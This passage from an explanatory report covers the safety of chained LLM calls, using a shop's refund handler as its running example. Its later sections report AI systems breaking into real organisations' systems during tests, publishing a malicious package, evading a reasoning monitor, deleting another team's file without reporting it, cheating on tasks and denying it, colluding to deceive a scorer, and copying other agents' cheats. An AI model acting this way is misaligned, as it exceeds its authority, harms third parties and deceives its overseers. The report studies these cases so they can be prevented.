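or zero if this is negative. Their example is a care-home robot with one layer that checks its plan, one that checks its surroundings and one that controls its movements. With illustrative rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.77. If failures were independent, the figure would be 0.787. If each layer also removed cases that the later ones would handle badly, raising their rates to 0.94 and 0.96, it would be 0.857.

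The range between the worst and best cases widens quickly as a chain grows. If each call keeps its contract on 98% of complaints, the share of complaints on which every call does so is:

| Calls | Worst case | Independent failures | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
| 20 | 60% | 66.8% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% | 98% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.3% | 98% |

In the worst case the calls fail on different complaints, and in the best case they all fail on the same ones.

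Confidence also falls when results for separate calls are combined. Suppose the shop runs each of its five calls 300 times and sees no breach of contract. It can then be 95% confident, for each call, that the call breaks its contract less than 1% of the time. For the whole chain, it is guaranteed only 75% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because the five 5% chances of error can add up to 25%. To raise that to 95%, it would need about 460 runs of each call without a breach. Bensalem and colleagues add that the usual statistics assume independent observations, but an agent's successive steps are not independent.

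They also argue that a safe agent needs at least three separately checked layers, because some facts become available only later. The general point is sensible, since the shop can compare a plan with its rules before the run but can't tell whether an order belongs to the customer until it has looked the order up. The argument for three layers is less convincing for the refund handler, because the third layer deals with physical movement.

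### Certificates for individual replies

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes sending a certificate with each important reply. The certificate contains a precise statement about data the pipeline extracted from the reply and a proof of that statement, which Lean can check without access to the model. The certificate is valid if the proof is correct and uses only the assumptions the certificate lists. These assumptions fall into four groups: Lean's own axioms, standard theorems that nobody has yet put into a suitable form in Lean, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements by a model or a person. Further work in mathematics could remove the second and third groups, but the judgements will remain.

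One kind of certificate concerns the evidence for an answer. One model splits the answer into weighted claims, and another checks whether the retrieved documents support each claim, contradict it, do both or do neither. The program releases the answer only if the supported claims carry enough weight and the contradicted claims carry little enough.

Suppose the reason for a refund contains five equally important claims. The documents support four, but the order record contradicts the claimed delivery date. A score that counted only support would be 80% and might pass. But the contradicted claim carries 20% of the weight, so if the shop allows at most 10% to be contradicted, the program blocks the answer. The certificate proves that the program added the weights and applied the limits correctly. It lists, among its assumptions, that the model compared the claims with the documents correctly.

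On questions from HotpotQA, this check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the good answers. The test protocol had been revised after earlier versions. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of good answers to catch every contradiction. In a test on a small file system, certificates for an agent's actions blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, which was more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden commands but short of the 95% target. The rest got through because the certificates' conditions did not cover them. Koomullil works at a company, Ascendr, and nobody else has repeated the tests yet.

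Koomullil also gives a formula for how large a change at the start of a chain can be without affecting any later decision:

B = minᵢ [ mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁) ]

The margin mᵢ is the largest change that step i can tolerate, and the gain gⱼ is the most that step j can magnify a change. If three steps each tolerate a change of 0.3 and the first two can each double a change, the steps limit the change in the chain's input to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 respectively, so the whole chain tolerates only 0.075. QUIVER's sensitivities are averages, so they can't be used as the gains in this formula. Lean has checked the proof for two steps, but not yet for longer chains.

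### How long a loop with a checker takes

Many programs have a model try again until a checker accepts its work. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, analyse such a loop for writing verified software. It has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding statements that remain true throughout each loop in the code, and having a solver prove the code correct. If an attempt at any stage succeeds with probability δ, that stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the expected total is

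E[n] = 4/δ

At δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts. Dantas and colleagues describe this figure as a ceiling for planning, but under their model 36% of runs would need more than eight attempts and about 1% would need more than 16.

The result assumes that δ is above zero and constant across stages and over time, that retries are independent, and that a failure never sends the program back to an earlier stage. The formula fails when tasks differ in difficulty. If δ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, the average δ is 0.5, but the expected number of attempts is 22. If the model cannot do a task at all, the loop never ends. The paper's 90,000 trials do not test these assumptions, because they used random numbers drawn from the same formula instead of a language model.

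The refund handler could use the same reasoning to plan for retries when a reply breaks its contract, but it would still need a retry limit.

### Whether the specification is right

The main objection to all these methods is that a program can be proved to meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. As Li and Song (2026) put it in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, automated verifiers "do not prove vague intentions; they prove explicit claims". For example, the approval rule for the refund plan relies on `request_approval_called`, which becomes true as soon as the program asks for approval, so the repaired plan passes the check and pays even if the manager refuses. Nikolaou and colleagues' rule for human approval in their security example has the same gap. The shop could close it by making `request_approval` stop the program unless the manager agrees.

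A model can check a program against descriptions in ordinary language, which avoids the need to write formal specifications. Li and Song tried this on 2,786 tests of whether C programs handle memory and numbers safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of 1,266 faults but raised false alarms in 354 of the 1,520 tests without a fault. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes but left 247 tests undecided. The model's verdicts are useful for finding faults, but they are not proofs.

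A better reply to the objection is that permissions are narrow enough to specify well. A program has a limited number of tools, and a rule such as "a new password must come from the user" is one line that the shop's staff can read. Garby and colleagues note that if a plan contains no `endorse`, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond what the tool library allows.

This reply is mostly right, but permissions can still be too loose or too strict. The conditions in Koomullil's file-system test allowed a third of the unsafe actions, while CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the Randori comparison but also prevented many legitimate banking tasks. The shop would therefore have to test its permissions on both honest and dishonest requests.

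## Which safety questions arise for services built on these chains?

Even a well-tested refund handler will sometimes give a customer a wrong answer or make a payment it shouldn't. The damage depends partly on factors outside the code, such as who must compensate the customer and whether an employee saw the decision in time. It also depends on the model, which may take harmful actions nobody asked for, and on the other services running beside the handler.

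### Who answers for a wrong reply

The best-known ruling on this subject concerns a refund from Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

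In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

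Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the reply was wrong, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that doing so had cost Moffatt money. The decision contains no evidence about testing, although Dingler presents the case as the result of an unevaluated chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning should still apply to the refund handler because it did not depend on the technology. If the fifth call produces a reply promising a customer 93 euros instead of 39, the shop can hardly argue that the model is responsible for the promise. The shop would be in a better position if it could show that it had tested the call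 and corrected earlier mistakes.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a general-purpose model and the company that builds a system on it. Since August 2025, model providers have had to document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A shop that develops a refund handler and runs it under its own name is the provider of that system. Since August 2026, the shop has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

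This division makes sense because each company can see different faults. The model's provider can't know that the shop's template fails to say which date starts the 30 days, and the shop can't examine how the provider trained the model. But contract and consumer law, not the Act, determine who compensates a customer for a wrongly refused refund. The customer's contract is with the shop, so if an unannounced model update caused the refusal, the shop would have to try to recover its loss from the provider.

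### Who sees a decision before it takes effect

An employee who checks every payment could stop a wrong one before any money moves. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 to learn how companies use such checks. The main survey results in their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production*, cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, although each question received fewer than 86 answers.

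Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of 31 systems, 74% relied on people to evaluate the outputs, 52% used language models as judges and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of steps in advance because they valued control more than autonomy. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another suggests repairs to live computer systems, and an engineer carries them out. Some teams have a model rate each response, then send experts the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

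Pan and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as fixed rates. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, and practice may have changed since 2025. A ten-step limit also offers little protection in a short chain. The refund handler has only five calls, so it could pay a customer and write the apology before reaching the limit. In Weng and colleagues' open-source agents, users never saw most of the outputs that could steer the program.

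The survey did not measure how many errors people catch. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, note that reviewers, experts as well as novices, tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. Their evidence is a 2010 review of research, which predates language models. Direct measurements from deployed chains would be more useful, but neither paper has any. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, the AI Act requires human oversight by people who are aware of this tendency to over-rely, though these duties start later than those on model providers.

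Abbas and colleagues offer a way to decide when a review is worth its cost. They calculate the expected cost of a request as

C = C_model + C_retries + C_review + Σ pₖLₖ

where pₖ is the probability of one kind of failure and Lₖ is the damage it does. Suppose one of the shop's payments in ten is wrong, each wrong payment does 40 euros of damage, and a review costs 2 euros. Without reviews, the expected damage is 4 euros per payment. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the cost of the review and the remaining damage is 2.80 euros. If they catch 40%, it is 4.40 euros, and the shop would be better off without them. Reviews save money here only if people catch more than half of the errors, so the shop needs to know its reviewers' catch rate. It could measure this by planting some wrong cases among the real ones.

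The calculation can mislead if the shop counts only its own losses, because a wrongly refused refund of 39 euros would then look like a saving. Abbas and colleagues therefore want L to include the harm to everyone affected. For harms that have no defensible price, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability that must not be exceeded, however much exceeding it would save. They also recommend separating what a model may write from what it may do. In customer support, for example, a model might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the refund.

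### When the model itself behaves badly

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

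The isolation of these tests thus depended on a sentence in the prompt, the weakest of the three levels of assurance that Weng and colleagues distinguish. A false statement in a prompt can also do more harm than an unenforced rule. A model may obey "never pay more than 200 euros" even if no code checks the amount, but a model wrongly told that it is isolated has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The shop could make a similar mistake by testing its handler with a prompt that says all payments are simulated while the program holds a live payment key.

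The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
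- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised this view in September, after researchers reran the models from partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

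Both explanations seem partly right. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, so closing the connection would have been enough. But correcting the prompt might not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

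These incidents are weak evidence about how a model would behave in a refund handler. In the tests, the models were asked to attack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, though Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

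Anthropic's test of whether its monitors would have caught the incidents is relevant to ordinary services. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. An employee who approves refunds after reading only the third call's one-sentence reason could be misled in the same way, so the employee should also see the order record and the customer's photograph.

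### How often models cheat on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures behaviour closer to everyday work. One of its tests, on reward hacking, counts how often agents cheat to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. These are the rates for seven of the 20 models:

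| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are informative, but the small ones may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The developer's name is a poor predictor of a model's score, since Google's models appear near both ends of the range in this table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

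A model that does well on this test may do worse on others. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection. The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the table, took unsanctioned actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In July, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five models in another of the institute's tests had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

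The harm a cheating model can do depends on what the program lets it do. The refund handler gives it few choices, but an agent with many tools and an instruction to clear the complaint queue could improve the shop's statistics by closing cases without solving them.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Suppose the shop has one chain that handles refunds and another that sends vouchers to unhappy customers. The first refunds 39 euros for the cracked kettle, and the second sends a 39-euro voucher for the same complaint. Each has followed its policy, but the shop has paid twice. Testing either chain alone would not reveal the problem.

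*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) claims that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to an attack, and reading the messages between the agents may not reveal it. The paper describes itself as anticipatory, since many of the threats it discusses are not yet common in practice. It also focuses on agents that make their own decisions and communicate freely, so it applies less to a fixed chain of five calls.

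Cheating can spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

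Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer.

The refund handler's prompts don't include its output on earlier complaints, so this kind of spread should not affect it. That would change if the shop began adding past cases as examples. Vaid's results suggest that the shop should then remove bad cases instead of leaving them in with a warning.

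Abbas and colleagues point out that a checker with a good average score may still miss the few errors that trigger irreversible actions.

### Many services on one model

The parts of a larger system may also belong to different companies. Suppose 100 shops each face a 1% chance per month that a model update will break their refund handler. If they use different models and the failures are independent, an average of one handler breaks per month, and the chance that ten or more break in the same month is below one in ten million. If they all use the same model and the update affects them alike, all 100 handlers break in one month out of 100 on average, and none break in the other months. The average number of failures is the same, but when all the handlers break together, customers can't avoid the problem by going to another shop, and every shop needs extra employees at once.

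Pan and colleagues found some evidence of this concentration. Seventeen of the 20 teams they interviewed used closed models, and ten named a Claude or GPT model. The study does not show that their services have failed together. Shops write different prompts, so an update that breaks one handler might not break another. Using several models doesn't necessarily make a service safer. Some teams use a small model for simple subtasks and a large one for difficult ones, so losing either could stop the service. A backup would need a second model that can do the same job, with prompts the shop has already tested on it. Even then, different models sometimes make the same mistakes, as they did on the questions about Colombian law.

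### The case for short calls

These risks don't make one long run safer than a chain of short, narrow calls, because a chain leaves a record at every step, and code or a person can check a value before the next call uses it. Long runs are hard to inspect, as Anthropic's incidents show. Each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company found one from January 2026 only in August because its first search had missed it.

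Short calls may also improve the model's judgement. Anthropic's researchers took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a result came from a real system than the original had been with the whole run in its context. Anthropic treats this as a sign of biased reasoning, but it also suggests that a fresh call with little context could be used to check a long run.

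Logging calls separately isn't enough to catch harmful combinations. An employee who reviewed each call separately would have approved both the refund and the voucher for the kettle. To catch the double payment, the shop has to record both under the same complaint and check the total.
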